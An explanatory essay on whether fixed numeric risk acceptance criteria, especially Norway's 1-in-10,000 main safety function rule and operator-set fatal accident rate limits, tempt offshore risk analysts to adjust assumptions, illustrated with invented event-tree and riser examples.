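# Do fixed numeric risk limits encourage manipulation of quantitative risk analyses?

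## How a calculated risk is compared with a fixed limit

A quantitative risk analysis (QRA) calculates how often to expect accidents of a given severity, for instance on an oil platform or at a chemical plant. Regulators and companies often set a limit, the risk acceptance criterion, before the analysis begins, and require the calculated risk to stay below it. Critics say that analysts are then tempted to adjust their assumptions until the result passes, so nobody learns much from the study. Defenders reply that decisions made without a number are harder to check and so easier to bend, because a company short of money can weigh safety against cost case by case without breaking any limit that outsiders can see. Abrahamsen, Aven and colleagues (2020) reviewed risk acceptance criteria for Norway's offshore safety regulator in *Bruk av risikoakseptkriterier*. They grant that a limit can help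 to secure a minimum level of safety and make decisions more transparent and consistent, but warn that numerical requirements easily lead to "triksing og fiksing" (roughly, "fiddling").

### A small event tree

How much an analyst can manipulate a calculated risk depends on how it is calculated. A QRA uses an event tree to combine event frequencies, conditional probabilities and models of fire, explosion and smoke. The analyst starts from an unwanted event and estimates how likely it is to escalate at each step. The example below is a gas leak on an imaginary platform, and all its figures are invented.

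| Step | Assumption | Frequency so far, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gas leaks | 0.2 leaks a year | 0.2 |
| The leak ignites | probability 0.01 | 0.002 |
| The fire spreads to other equipment | probability 0.15 | 0.0003 |
| At least one person dies | probability 0.4 | 0.00012 |

The last figure is 1.2 in 10,000 a year, or about one fatal fire every 8,300 years. A real analysis adds up the branches of many such trees, but calculates each branch by the same multiplication.

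Suppose the limit for this kind of accident is 1 in 10,000 (0.0001) a year. The platform fails with an ignition probability of 0.01. If the analyst uses 0.008 instead, the calculated risk drops to 0.000096 and the platform passes, although nothing on it has changed. Few people could say with confidence which ignition probability is right.

### What R and R0 stand for

Fatal fires per year is only one way to express the result. The fatal accident rate (FAR) is the expected number of deaths per 100 million hours of exposure. Individual risk is the yearly probability that a given person, or a typical member of a group, dies in an accident. To get from the first to the second, multiply the FAR by the hours a person spends exposed in a year and divide by 100 million. Abrahamsen and colleagues give 2,920 hours, a third of the year, as typical for an offshore worker, so a FAR of 10 corresponds to

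10 × 2,920 / 100,000,000 = 0.00029,

a yearly chance of death of about 1 in 3,400.

Impairment frequency is how often per year a refuge or safety function can be expected to fail within the time it must last. It does not count deaths. Britain has a standard of this type for the temporary refuge, the protected place on an offshore installation where people gather and wait for evacuation. Norway has a 1-in-10,000 rule for "main safety functions" such as the load-bearing structure. Vatn's *A discussion of the acceptable risk problem* suggests a similar limit, on the probability that an accident blocks every escape route from the central parts of a platform within an hour. To calculate impairment frequency in the tree above, the analyst would replace the last row with the probability that smoke or heat makes the refuge unusable too early. If that probability were 0.3, the impairment frequency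 would be 0.00009 a year.

Abrahamsen and colleagues write most such measures in one form:

R = c · E[Y | K]

Y is the harm, such as the number of deaths, and E is its expected value. The constant c only sets the scale; for the FAR it is 100 million divided by the hours of exposure. K is the knowledge behind the calculation, including the data, models and assumptions. The criterion is R < R0, where R0 is the limit.

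K is easy to overlook, but two competent teams with different data and models can calculate different values of R for the same platform. Specialists disagree about what to do when K is weak. Vatn would have the analyst give weights to the competing models and inputs, average over them, and compare the resulting single probability with the limit. Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000 and an analyst gives equal weight to two models, which yield 0.2 and 1.6 in 10,000. The average is 0.9 in 10,000, so the design passes even though one model puts it well over the limit. Vatn accepts this because the average already expresses how strongly the analyst believes the accident will happen. Abrahamsen and colleagues disagree. For them, even a result of 0.6 in 10,000 does not settle whether the design is acceptable if the knowledge behind it is poor. Vatn's rule gives a definite answer, but that answer depends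 partly on weights that the analyst has to judge and nobody can look up.

### ALARP and the three bands

A risk that meets the limit may still have to be reduced. British employers must reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), a test that dates from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, Edwards v National Coal Board. An employer who declines a safety measure has to show that the money, time or trouble it would take is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would avert. Employers must therefore adopt a measure that costs slightly more than it is worth, even though it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for inspectors at the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives two deliberately easy examples. It would be grossly disproportionate to spend £1 million to spare five employees bruised knees, but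 not to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people. HSE concedes that there is no simple formula for the cases in between.

HSE combines the limit and the ALARP test in a diagram with three bands. Its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* (COMAH is the British regime for sites with major accident hazards) traces the bands to a 1992 document on nuclear power stations. Most analysts now use the figures from HSE's 2001 report *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*.

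| Band | Individual risk of death per year | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | the activity must change or stop, whatever its benefits, save in exceptional cases |
| Tolerable | between the upper and lower boundaries | the activity may go on if the risk is ALARP |
| Broadly acceptable | below 1 in a million | the regulator usually asks for no more, unless a reasonably practicable measure is available |

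HSE describes these figures as guidelines, not "rigid benchmarks", and remarks that the upper limits "rarely bite". Its own statistics support this. In 1999/2000 the yearly death rate in mining and quarrying, a category that included offshore oil and gas, was 1 in 14,564, about one-fifteenth of the 1 in 1,000 limit for workers. That is an average, and some small group of workers may have been much closer to the limit. In *Risk Acceptance and Cost Benefit Criteria Applied in the Maritime Industry*, Spouge, Skjong and Olufsen (2015) found the same limit in use for British offshore workers and for ships' crews, and thought most ships would comply with limits of this kind. The framework is still in force. In June 2025 HSE was moving it to web pages and did not intend to change its principles.

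A limit is slack if ordinary designs pass it easily, and binding if they come close to breaching it. Nobody has much reason to understate a risk that is already far below the limit. Where the upper limit is slack, the company and regulator argue instead about whether the risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The company may then have to estimate costs and benefits, and HSE itself says this calculation involves many assumptions and uncertainties.

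### Five things that "manipulation" can mean

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. They start trying to change the measure itself, which weakens its connection with what it stood for. Abrahamsen and colleagues make much the same point about risk limits, but they base it on the quality management literature, not on a count of offshore analyses. The law does not specify what analysts do, and people who allege manipulation mean at least five different things.

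The crudest form of manipulation is falsifying inputs. A company might leave leaks out of its records or report a fire pump test that nobody carried out. This is fraud, and it usually leaves evidence such as original logs that differ from the report, a second measurement that disagrees with the first, or a witness.

In **favourable adjustment**, the analyst makes no false statement but chooses, among the assumptions a competent colleague could defend, those that bring the result under the limit, as with the ignition probability of 0.008. Abrahamsen and colleagues warn that when a company plans a short but dangerous operation that seems necessary, and the calculated risk is far above the limit, someone may be tempted to adjust either the risk figures or the limit. They cite no case of this.

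An investigator could look for favourable adjustment by collecting a large number of analyses and checking whether the results bunch just under the limit, with few just above it. Such bunching may come from favourable assumptions, but it may also come from safer designs. Designers add fire walls and vents until the calculation passes, which is the purpose of the limit. Abrahamsen and colleagues report that safety staff on design projects argue for robust layouts to stay under 1 in 10,000 in a later explosion analysis. The investigator would therefore also have to check whether the design changed between the failing and passing versions, or only the assumptions.

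Later experience can also contradict an estimate, though less often than one would hope. Fifty platforms like the imaginary one would have about 100 leaks in ten years, enough to test the estimated leak frequency. The expected number of ignitions would be 1 if the probability that a leak ignites is 0.01, and 0.8 if it is 0.008, which is too small a difference to detect in a ten-year record. The expected number of fatal fires would be 0.06, so the record would probably include none.

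An analyst can also change whether a risk meets the limit, without changing any assumptions, by **choosing the measure or the system boundary**. If ten of 150 workers have a FAR of 64, the other 140 have a FAR of 4, and all work the same hours, the average is 8, which satisfies a limit of 10. Yet each of the ten faces a yearly chance of death of about 1 in 535, which is in HSE's unacceptable band. Similarly, if a site has five accident scenarios, each with a frequency of 0.6 in 10,000 a year, each scenario meets a limit of 1 in 10,000 when tested singly, but the site as a whole, at 3 in 10,000, does not. In *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018), consultants who meet such mismatches in practice, find them to be common in British industry. They treat them as mistakes, some of which make the requirement stricter than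 it should be, whereas a charge of manipulation would need errors mainly in one direction. Recalculating the same risks with the other measure, or for the whole site, shows whether the choice determined the result.

Rerunning an analysis until it passes can mislead even if everyone is honest at every step. Suppose the data are so poor that a design which should fail has a 30 per cent chance of coming out under the limit. If analysts redo each failed analysis and file the first one that passes, allowing up to three independent attempts raises that chance to 66 per cent (1 − 0.7³). The bias comes entirely from the decision when to stop, even though no one has picked a convenient assumption. The final report will not reveal this, but dated drafts might, if they show several revisions for analyses that first failed and none for those that passed at once.

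Analysts have no need to manipulate their results if the limit is set so loosely that nothing fails. Abrahamsen and colleagues argue that a company that writes its own limit would be irrational to set anything but a loose one, because a strict limit only narrows its later choices. The sign of a loose limit is that results fall far below it, rather than bunching just under it, and no failures are on record. This pattern does not prove intent, because a limit can be loose for other reasons. HSE explains that its upper limits were meant for the activities that are hardest to control, and Vatn believes that companies often define their criteria rather arbitrarily, which is not manipulation either.

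### Refinement and adjustment

Analysts often have a good reason to revise a result that exceeds the limit. Many deal with uncertainty by making cautious assumptions, because a design that passes under them has some margin. If the design fails, it is sensible to replace a cautious figure with a more accurate one. The ignition probability of 0.01 might come from records of older platforms, and the 0.008 from a study of this platform's ventilation and gas detectors. This refinement is legitimate, but it changes the probability from 0.01 to 0.008, just as the favourable adjustment did.

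Abrahamsen and colleagues question the use of cautious assumptions. Nobody knows how large a margin they add, and the limit has to be fairly loose for designs to pass under them. The assumptions also make the analysis nearly useless for comparing designs. These are good reasons to remove them, and a rule against all revision would leave the analysis worse.

The difference is what the analyst would have done with the opposite answer. Someone who is refining an estimate would accept the ventilation study even if it put the ignition probability at 0.012, and would look for assumptions that were too optimistic as readily as for those that were too cautious. Someone who refines only after a failure is rerunning the analysis until it passes, even if each revision is sound. An outsider can see very little of this. The regulator receives a report that gives an ignition probability of 0.008, cites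 the ventilation study and shows a result under the limit, and the arithmetic is correct. Nobody commissioned a study of the escalation probability, because the result had already passed, so the regulator has no such study to check. Seeing earlier drafts would help, as would a second team that works without knowing the first result, but two honest teams may well disagree about an ignition probability by more than the fifth that decided this case.

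## Norway's 1-in-10,000 rule for main safety functions

Such a small disagreement matters only where designs come close to a limit. Designs in Norwegian waters seldom come close to the limits on the fatal accident rate, because operators set those limits themselves, and set them generously. The state's stricter rule requires a platform to keep its main safety functions under any accidental or natural load with a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000 or more. Vinnem (2021), in *Bør Petroleumstilsynet endre sine krav til toleransegrenser for risiko?*, describes this as the strictest criterion in practice for new production platforms for many years. If fixed limits push Norwegian analysts to adjust their results favourably, the adjustments are most likely to appear in analyses that test this criterion.

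### From the Kielland accident to today's regulations

In 1980 the Alexander Kielland, a floating platform converted into living quarters, lost one of its five legs and capsized. The accident killed 123 people and is still the deadliest in the Norwegian petroleum industry. Until then, many authorities had written detailed and partly contradictory rules for offshore work. In September 1981 the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate, which then regulated safety, issued a guideline for evaluating platform concepts. It required the yearly probability of each of nine types of accident to be below 1 in 10,000, and their total yearly probability to be below 1 in 1,000.

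The second requirement added very little to the first. Nine probabilities that are each below 1 in 10,000 add up to less than 9 in 10,000, so a platform that met the limit for each type of accident also met the limit for the total, unless it faced some serious accident outside the nine types.

Specialists disagree about who came up with the number. Abrahamsen and colleagues rely on a 2014 talk by Odd Tveit, who traced it to the "hundred-year wave" and the "ten-thousand-year wave", terms that the classification society Veritas (now DNV) had introduced to the Directorate. Vinnem, a consultant on offshore risk, finds the link to DNV hard to recognise and credits a research project in the Directorate's own safety department. Both accounts describe the number as a cut-off for how rare an accident had to be before designers could ignore it, which is different from a limit on the total risk.

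The phrase "acceptance criteria for risk" entered the regulations only in 1991, when operators had to start setting such criteria themselves. The state kept the rule about loads. Vinnem attributes this division to the legal position that licence holders and operators are responsible for safe operation. The common view was therefore that the authorities could not define how much risk to people is tolerable. They could, however, define how strong a platform must be. Since accidents kill many people mainly through the loss of a main safety function, the rule about strength also indirectly limits the risk to people.

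The rule now stands in *The facilities regulations* (2010) of the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority, which took over the Directorate's safety work. The Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *§ 7 Main safety functions* lists five things that a platform must maintain in an accident:

1. preventing the accident from escalating, so that nobody outside the immediate fire area is injured;
2. the capacity of the main load-bearing structures;
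3. protection of the rooms that people need for fighting the accident;
4. protection of the platform's safe areas;
5. at least one escape route from every area where there are people.

The structures, rooms and safe areas must last until everyone has left the platform. The escape routes and the barrier against escalation must last until people have left the areas around the fire. Both periods include time for search and rescue.

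The 1-in-10,000 figure is in the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *§ 11 Loads, load effects and resistance*, whose wording dates from 2015. A load here is anything the platform has to withstand, such as the pressure of an explosion, the heat of a fire or the force of a wave. Designers must ensure that accidental and environmental loads "with an annual likelihood greater than or equal to 1x10-4" do not cause the loss of a main safety function. In practice, they look for the strongest load that meets that threshold and build the platform to withstand it. This is a minimum, and the regulations also require solutions that are as robust and simple as possible and a major accident risk that is as low as possible.

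### How an explosion analysis produces a design load

For fires in the process equipment, designers can work from a worst case. According to Abrahamsen and colleagues, current practice is that a platform must cope with the worst credible fire, provided that the equipment's isolation and shutdown systems work. Designers cannot take this approach with explosions, because in many areas no affordable structure would survive every physically possible explosion. Lloyd's Register's *Guidance notes for calculation of probabilistic explosion loads* (2013) gives the same reason for deriving explosion loads from probabilities.

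The analyst first divides the possible leaks into many cases that differ in the size and direction of the leak, the wind, and the place and moment of ignition, then estimates how often each will occur. A simulation program calculates the pressure that each case would put on a structure such as the wall between the process area and the living quarters. One such program, FLACS, is based on explosion experiments. The analyst sorts the cases from the highest pressure to the lowest and adds up their frequencies in that order. The result is a pressure exceedance curve, which shows how many explosions per year are expected to reach or exceed each pressure. The wall must withstand at least the pressure at which the curve reaches 1 in 10,000 per year.

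The table shows a few points on such a curve for the imaginary platform used earlier, which has 0.2 gas leaks a year. The figures are again invented.

| Pressure on the wall (bar) | Explosions at least this strong, per year, if 0.01 of leaks ignite | The same if 0.008 of leaks ignite |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0008 | 0.00064 |
| 0.3 | 0.0003 | 0.00024 |
| 0.5 | 0.00015 | 0.00012 |
| 0.7 | 0.0001 | 0.00008 |
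| 1.0 | 0.00005 | 0.00004 |

With an ignition probability of 0.01, the wall has to withstand 0.7 bar. With 0.008, every frequency falls by a fifth and the curve reaches 1 in 10,000 at about 0.6 bar. Both walls comply with the rule, so the favourable assumption here leads to a weaker wall rather than making a failing design pass.

This makes favourable adjustment harder to detect. An investigator who looked for results bunched just under the limit would find them everywhere, because designers take the load from the curve at exactly 1 in 10,000 and build to it. Honest and slanted analyses would both show a wall that just meets the limit. They would differ in the pressure they calculated, and the investigator would need a second, independent analysis of the same module to detect the difference.

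Waves are easier to assess because analysts have a lot of data on them, although Abrahamsen and colleagues question how well past waves represent a changing climate. They note that engineers have to trust the models for explosions.

The regulations do take some choices away from the analyst, who may not assume that fire water will reduce the loads from fires and explosions. However mild a fire the analysis predicts, walls between main areas that could face a burning leak of oil or gas must meet at least fire class H-0, which means holding back flames and smoke for two hours in a standard test. Where the loads are uncertain, the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority recommends measurements or model experiments. These provisions limit how much a company can save through a favourable assumption about a fire, but they do less to limit assumptions about the pressure of an explosion.

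### Six risers or seven

A riser is a pipe that carries oil or gas between the seabed and the platform. If one leaks and the leak ignites, burning oil or gas on the sea can heat the other risers until they fail too, and the fire may then cut some people off from the lifeboats. Insulating the risers (passive fire protection) reduces this danger but costs money. Abrahamsen and colleagues use this decision about insulation to show how the 1-in-10,000 rule can affect a choice that managers ought to understand.

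The analyst takes a leak frequency per riser from the record of similar risers, then multiplies it by the number of risers and by the probability that a leak leads to the loss of a main safety function. Each additional riser therefore adds the same amount to the calculated risk, until one more takes it over the limit. In the report's example, six risers are acceptable and seven are not.

The report gives no figures for the steps. Suppose each riser leaks 0.001 times a year and a leak has a 0.015 chance of causing the loss of a function. These numbers and those in the table are invented for illustration.

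| Number of risers | Losses per year at a chance of 0.015 | Losses per year at a chance of 0.014 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.00009 (passes) | 0.000084 (passes) |
| 7 | 0.000105 (fails) | 0.000098 (passes) |
| 8 | 0.00012 (fails) | 0.000112 (fails) |

An analyst who lowers the chance from 0.015 to 0.014 saves the owner of a seven-riser platform the cost of insulation. The analyst can do this without appearing to make a decision about insulation. The 0.015 might be the product of a 0.1 chance that the leak ignites, a 0.3 chance that the fire brings down another riser, and a 0.5 chance that this happens before everyone has reached the lifeboats. Changing the 0.5 to 0.47 is enough. The analyst also has to decide which older risers are similar enough to include in the leak record, and leaving out a few bad ones would have the same effect.

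As with the ignition probability, accidents are too rare for the operating record to prove such an analyst wrong. No one outside the company has to approve the estimate either. A government-appointed expert group found in 2013 that neither the Norwegian regulations nor the way the regulator applied them provided for explicit approval of risk analyses. Vinnem, who quotes the group, considered its description still largely accurate in 2021.

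The outcome is defensible, since seven risers are more dangerous than six and any rule that turns a gradually rising risk into a yes or a no must have a cutoff somewhere. Abrahamsen and colleagues object mainly that the decision-makers do not see the cutoff. In effect the analysis applies a simple principle, "insulate from the seventh riser on", but hides it in calculations and terminology that outsiders often cannot follow. Managers then leave the judgement to the analyst, so it depends on the assumptions and the choice of method. They should ask whether they can accept that a fire may spread from riser to riser and keep some of the crew from the lifeboats, and whether it makes sense for the number of pipes to decide this.

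The hidden principle also makes manipulation harder to notice. If the company had written down "insulate from the seventh riser on", a proposal to change this to the eighth would need a reason that managers, unions and the regulator could discuss. Changing 0.5 to 0.47 would have the same effect, but few people outside the analysis team would notice. Abrahamsen and colleagues do not accuse anyone of doing this, but their example shows that an analyst could decide where the insulation starts without telling anyone, or by accident.

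### What counts as losing a function

The rule also depends on what the main safety functions mean. Abrahamsen and colleagues write that the functions have no unambiguous, objective interpretation, and that this has caused much discussion. Section 7 requires the functions to be defined clearly for each platform, so much of the interpretation falls to the company whose design has to meet the limit.

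Time is one source of ambiguity. Suppose a fire would weaken a supporting column after 45 minutes. The fire counts against the limit if evacuation, search and rescue take 50 minutes, because the platform loses its structure before they are finished, but it does not count if they take 40. An analyst can lower the calculated frequency by assuming a faster evacuation, without changing any figure for leaks, ignition or heat.

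The first function on the list protects people "outside the immediate fire area", so its scope depends on where that area ends. The Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority defines a fire area as one separated from other areas by a fire or explosion wall, or by enough distance, so that the design load does not spread the fire. A company that treats two neighbouring modules as one fire area has fewer people outside it to protect. If it treats them as two, it has to count every fire that spreads from one to the other and injures someone there.

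Section 7 partly addresses this problem by requiring clear definitions, which would help most if the company fixed them before it saw any results. A definition revised after an analysis shows that the limit is exceeded is open to the same suspicion as a revised ignition probability.

Some of Norway's newest platforms have no permanent crew, and people visit them only a few times a year. Vinnem finds it unclear whether unmanned production platforms must meet the limits on main safety functions whenever people are on board, or whether a higher risk is acceptable because the visits are short. The choice can decide whether a platform meets the limit. For example, a platform where fire would block the escape routes once in 1,000 years has ten times the permitted risk, so it fails under the first interpretation. But if people spend ten days a year there and fires are equally likely on every day,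 the probability that one blocks the routes during a visit is 0.001 × 10/365, or about 0.27 in 10,000 a year, which is below the limit.

Vinnem rejects this reasoning because some workers may spend most of their time travelling from one unmanned platform to the next and would face the higher risk at each. The assumption that fires are equally likely every day is also favourable. Abrahamsen and colleagues report that a substantial share of the gas and oil leaks on the Norwegian shelf occur during maintenance and testing, which is the work that visitors to an unmanned platform come to do.

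### Adding up the loads

Loads can each meet the limit while their total exceeds it, as happened with the five accident scenarios at one site. Suppose that explosions, fires, ship collisions, falling objects and extreme waves would each destroy the load-bearing structure 0.95 times in 10,000 years on average. Each load would meet the limit, but together they would destroy the structure 4.75 times in 10,000 years, nearly five times the limit. Over a working life of 30 years, the probability of losing the structure would be about 1.4 per cent, compared with 0.3 per cent for a platform whose total was 1 in 10,000 a year.

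Section 11 does not settle whether designers should add the categories together. It is worded in terms of loads with a given yearly likelihood, and the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority refers designers to an appendix of the industry standard NORSOK Z-013 for assessing the loss of a function. The 1981 guideline explicitly applied the lower figure to each type of accident and allowed a total ten times as high, which is consistent with reading Section 11 as a cut-off for single loads.

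The same question arises for the five functions. Section 11 protects each of them, but their loss frequencies cannot simply be added, because one large explosion may destroy a wall, block the escape routes and bring down part of the structure, and the sum would count it several times. Looking only at the worst function would miss accidents that destroy another function but leave the worst one intact.

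Testing each category separately is not manipulation if everyone knows the rule works this way and uses the same categories, but it does mean that "1 in 10,000" should not be read as the probability that a platform loses a main safety function. Deciding where a category ends leaves more room for manipulation. In the riser example, the analyst adds up the leaks from all the risers and compares the sum with the limit. If each riser were its own category, the calculated risk would be 0.000015 for each, and a platform could have any number of them without insulation. Nobody proposes this, but more plausible divisions are possible, such as separating fires on the sea from fires on deck. The Directorate removed this choice in 1981 by naming the nine types itself.

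### Safety engineers and the threat of a breach

The rule seems to encourage analysts to adjust assumptions, but it also makes platforms safer, according to Abrahamsen and colleagues, who are critical of numerical limits in general. Codes and standards determine most of the choices that affect major accidents. For the decisions that risk assessments do influence, the limit on the loss of main safety functions is the most important criterion while engineers are developing the design. The limits on risk to people also formally apply but have very little influence.

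Abrahamsen and colleagues describe how the limit influences design through the threat of a failed analysis. The project team often belongs to a contractor, whose job ends when the design is finished. The operator will use the platform for decades, but during the project there may be pressure to choose whatever keeps the project running well, and investment costs often take priority over operating costs. Safety engineers who want a sturdier layout need an argument that will persuade the project team, so they warn that without robust choices now, the explosion analysis may later come out above 1 in 10,000. Abrahamsen and colleagues compare the limit to a "ris bak speilet", literally a birch rod behind the mirror, kept in view as a warning.

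This is the authors' own professional experience, and they do not say how often it happens. It still deserves some weight because it goes against their general argument. Vinnem, who opposes abolishing the criteria, even complains that their preference for having no general requirement is obvious in the report.

The threat works only if the project team believes that a breach would be expensive. If everyone expected the analyst to find a more convenient ignition probability, nobody would pay for a stronger wall in advance. Safety engineers still use the threat and find it useful, which suggests that project teams do not regard the result as freely adjustable. Analysts could still make small adjustments to a result that is slightly too high, because the threat would still work for designs that are far from passing.

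A design can also change in response to the limit without becoming safer. Current analyses count each additional shutdown valve as another place where gas can leak, so a design with fewer valves has a lower calculated leak frequency. But Abrahamsen and colleagues point out that additional valves can simplify maintenance, because workers have fewer steps to perform in the right order and so fewer chances to cause a leak by mistake. The analyses capture little of this benefit. A team that removes valves to get under the limit may therefore make leaks more likely, even if it reports the change truthfully.

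The limit may even be used to justify less robust platforms. Early designers had little experience and little ability to analyze risks, so they tended to build in large margins. Abrahamsen and colleagues expect pressure to use risk analyses and acceptance criteria to justify cutting these margins in new projects, and ask whether anyone would build Troll A, a huge concrete gas platform, as robustly today. A company could make such cuts without any false or slanted assumption. If a wall could withstand an explosion far rarer than 1 in 10,000, the company can point to the limit and order a thinner one. The regulations also require the most robust solutions possible, which ought to prevent this, but that requirement has no numeric threshold and is harder to enforce.

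### Late results and the evidence of adjustment

Timing probably has a large effect on whether the rule leads to sturdier walls or to more convenient assumptions. Consultants usually carry out the risk analysis, while engineers at another company develop the design. According to Abrahamsen and colleagues, the consultants send their analysis to the engineering company for approval, and it then goes to the operator for a second approval. By the time the design team gets the results, it may already have made the decisions that the analysis was supposed to inform. The analysis then serves only to verify that the platform meets the limit.

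A breach at that stage is awkward for the analyst. Early in the project, an engineer can move equipment or strengthen a wall on a drawing. Once suppliers are building the wall, the same change may cost a great deal, while revisiting the ignition probability takes a few days of work. If the finished wall withstands 0.6 bar and the analysis calls for 0.7, using an ignition probability of 0.008 removes the breach. That figure may also be the better estimate, but the incentive to look for it comes entirely from the cost of changing the wall.

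The situation has improved in recent years. More projects now include explosion specialists in the design team, where they compare alternative layouts before one is chosen. The specialists report having more influence on the design, and project managers find their advice more useful. This reduces the temptation to make favourable assumptions, even though the limit is unchanged, because an analyst who can still get a wall strengthened has less need of them.

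The evidence for actual cases is testimony. Vinnem writes that there are a few examples of decisions that companies probably made for economic reasons but presented as based on risk. He does not name the projects or connect them with the 1-in-10,000 rule. The riser example from Abrahamsen and colleagues is not about a particular platform. Neither report compares a failed analysis of a named platform with the version that later passed. An outsider could use such a comparison to check whether the wall had become stronger or only the ignition probability had changed.

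## Fatal accident rate limits that Norwegian operators set for themselves

Such a comparison would be hard to find for the limits on risk to people, because analyses rarely fail to meet them. The companies choose these limits themselves, so a company that wants its analyses to pass can set a lenient limit before the analysis begins.

### What Section 9 requires

The duty to set limits comes from Section 9 of Norway's Management Regulations, Havtil's *Acceptance criteria for major accident risk and environmental risk*. (Havtil is the Norwegian short name of the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority.) Whoever operates a field or a mobile rig must set acceptance criteria for four things:

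1. the people on the installation as a whole, and any groups exposed to particular risk;
2. the loss of main safety functions;
3. acute pollution;
4. damage to third parties.

The state supplies a number only for the second, through the 1-in-10,000 rule. For people, Section 9 sets no maximum for the limit and does not specify whether the company should express it as a fatal accident rate (FAR), an individual risk or something else. Under the accompanying guideline, the criteria need only suit the analyses and help with decisions, and operators in the same area should cooperate so that their criteria take a comparable form.

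Under the guideline, a company also may not use a risk calculation to set aside a specific requirement elsewhere in the safety rules, and it must consider reducing the risk further even when the calculated risk is within the limit.

Norway's rules on free-fall lifeboats with spare capacity and on firewater systems are an important safeguard. Together with the rule on main safety functions, they help prevent the consequences that the companies' high limits might otherwise have. According to Vinnem, no other country with risk-based regulations has the lifeboat and firewater rules in the same form. He has much less faith in the duty to keep reducing risk, which in his view has never shaped the companies' work. One reason may be that Norway does not require companies to document how they carry out this duty, whereas British operators must record the measures they rejected as well as those they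 adopted.

### A limit ten times the predicted risk

*Assessment of risk tolerance for future autonomous offshore installations* (Vinnem, 2021) showed that almost all Norwegian operators require the average fatal accident rate (FAR) for everyone on a production installation to stay below 10. This limit has not changed in more than 20 years. For the most exposed group, most companies use a limit of 20 and one uses 25.

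For someone who spends 2,920 hours a year offshore, the figures translate as follows.

| FAR | Where the figure comes from | Yearly chance of death |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | roughly the predicted average on production installations | 1 in 34,000 |
| 10 | the companies' limit for the average | 1 in 3,400 |
| 20 | most companies' limit for the most exposed group | 1 in 1,700 |
| 25 | one company's limit for that group | 1 in 1,370 |

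All of these limits are stricter than the British upper limit of 1 in 1,000 for workers, which would be a FAR of about 34. They are still far above the risk that Norwegian workers seem to face.

*Evaluation of Personnel Risk Levels* (Vinnem and Røed, 2020) predicts future offshore deaths as background for setting fatal accident rate (FAR) limits. Vinnem gives a predicted FAR of slightly over 1 for production installations and slightly over 2 for mobile drilling rigs, based on statistics up to 2017. Worldwide FAR figures for 2007 to 2017, which include helicopter accidents, are also closer to 1 than to 10.

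Multiplying the limit by the hours of exposure gives the number of deaths it would allow. People worked 27.8 million hours on Norwegian production installations in 2020. They also sleep and rest on board, so Vinnem doubles this to about 55.5 million hours of exposure. A FAR of 10 then corresponds to

10 × 55,500,000 / 100,000,000 = 5.55 deaths a year.

Vinnem writes in his report for the regulator that the limit corresponds to about one death every second year. That is too low by a factor of ten, since one death every second year corresponds to a FAR of about 1. The correct figure strengthens his argument. If every production installation had been exactly at the limit for 20 years, with 2020's hours each year, about 111 people would have died. There were two fatal accidents on these installations from 2001 to 2020, the later one on Oseberg B in 2009.

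The record alone makes offshore work look safer than it is. If one person died in each of those two accidents, the recorded FAR is only about 0.2, but a single large explosion could kill more people than all the falls and crushing accidents of two decades. Vinnem compares the two accidents with the 13 deaths on production installations in the previous 20 years, a period that starts the year after the Kielland accident. Norway has had no major accident with deaths offshore for more than 35 years. The predicted FAR allows for major accidents, so it is the better figure to compare with the limit.

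Vinnem also writes that fatal accident statistics show an almost tenfold fall in risk while the limits stayed the same. The factor of ten is only a rough estimate, because the death counts he gives show a smaller fall and two accidents are too few to measure a rate precisely. Vinnem puts the risk 30 years ago, when the requirements were written, at ten times today's level or more. If that is about right, the FAR was then around 10, close to a limit of 10. The companies may therefore have chosen a fairly demanding limit and kept it as their platforms became safer.

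Vinnem assumes operators keep the limit at 10 because a high limit leaves them free to develop unconventional platforms, which may protect people less well or would be expensive to make equally safe. Habit could also explain it. Abrahamsen and colleagues note that companies typically base the level on earlier practice, and companies that had each worked out the best limit for their own business would probably not all have arrived at 10. Either explanation could be true without anyone having slanted an analysis.

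### Why nobody needs to adjust the analysis

With a limit this slack, even a very large change in an assumption doesn't affect whether a platform passes. Suppose the calculated FAR on a platform is 1.2, of which gas fires contribute 0.3. If the analyst made the ignition probability ten times as high, the contribution from fires would rise to 3.0 and the total to 3.9, and the platform would still pass easily. Under the 1-in-10,000 rule, changing the same probability by a fifth can change how strong a wall has to be.

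A lack of results just under 10 would therefore not show that these analysts are more honest than those who calculate explosion loads. An average can still hide exceptions. A crew with an unusually dangerous job may come close to the limit of 20 for the most exposed group, which would again give an analyst a reason to look for a lower figure.

However, comparing a platform's FAR with such a weak limit gives the company almost no information. When the regulator commissioned the review by Abrahamsen and colleagues, it observed that many analyses are done to compare results with criteria that they clearly meet by a wide margin, which it called "trivial" verification. A platform with a FAR of 3 is about three times as dangerous as the predicted average, yet it uses less than a third of what the limit allows. Abrahamsen and colleagues think that weak criteria may lead companies to pay less attention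 to risk, because meeting the minimum becomes the main goal.

They also mention an alternative that nobody has introduced, a limit that falls by a fixed percentage each year. If the operators had started with their limit of 10 in 2000 and lowered it by 10 per cent a year, it would have reached 1.2 in 2020, very close to the predicted average. Many platforms would then have been near or above the limit. Some operators would have improved their platforms, and others would have asked their consultants to reconsider the ignition probability in order to lower the calculated risk.

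### Should the state choose the number?

Economists would expect companies to set loose limits even if nobody acts in bad faith. In *Why risk acceptance criteria need to be defined by the authorities*, Abrahamsen and Aven (2012) apply expected utility theory, which weighs the value of each possible outcome by its probability. They conclude that if a country uses risk acceptance criteria, the authorities should set them, because limits set by industry would not in general serve society as a whole. They and their co-authors explain in the 2020 review that an accident also causes losses to people outside the company, and the company has no reason to count these in full when it decides how much to spend on safety.

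An invented example shows how this affects the limit. A fire wall costs 40 million kroner and lowers the probability of a major accident over the platform's life by one percentage point. Such an accident would cost the company 3 billion kroner and everyone else 5 billion.

- The company gains 0.01 × 3 billion = 30 million kroner from the wall, so it does not build it.
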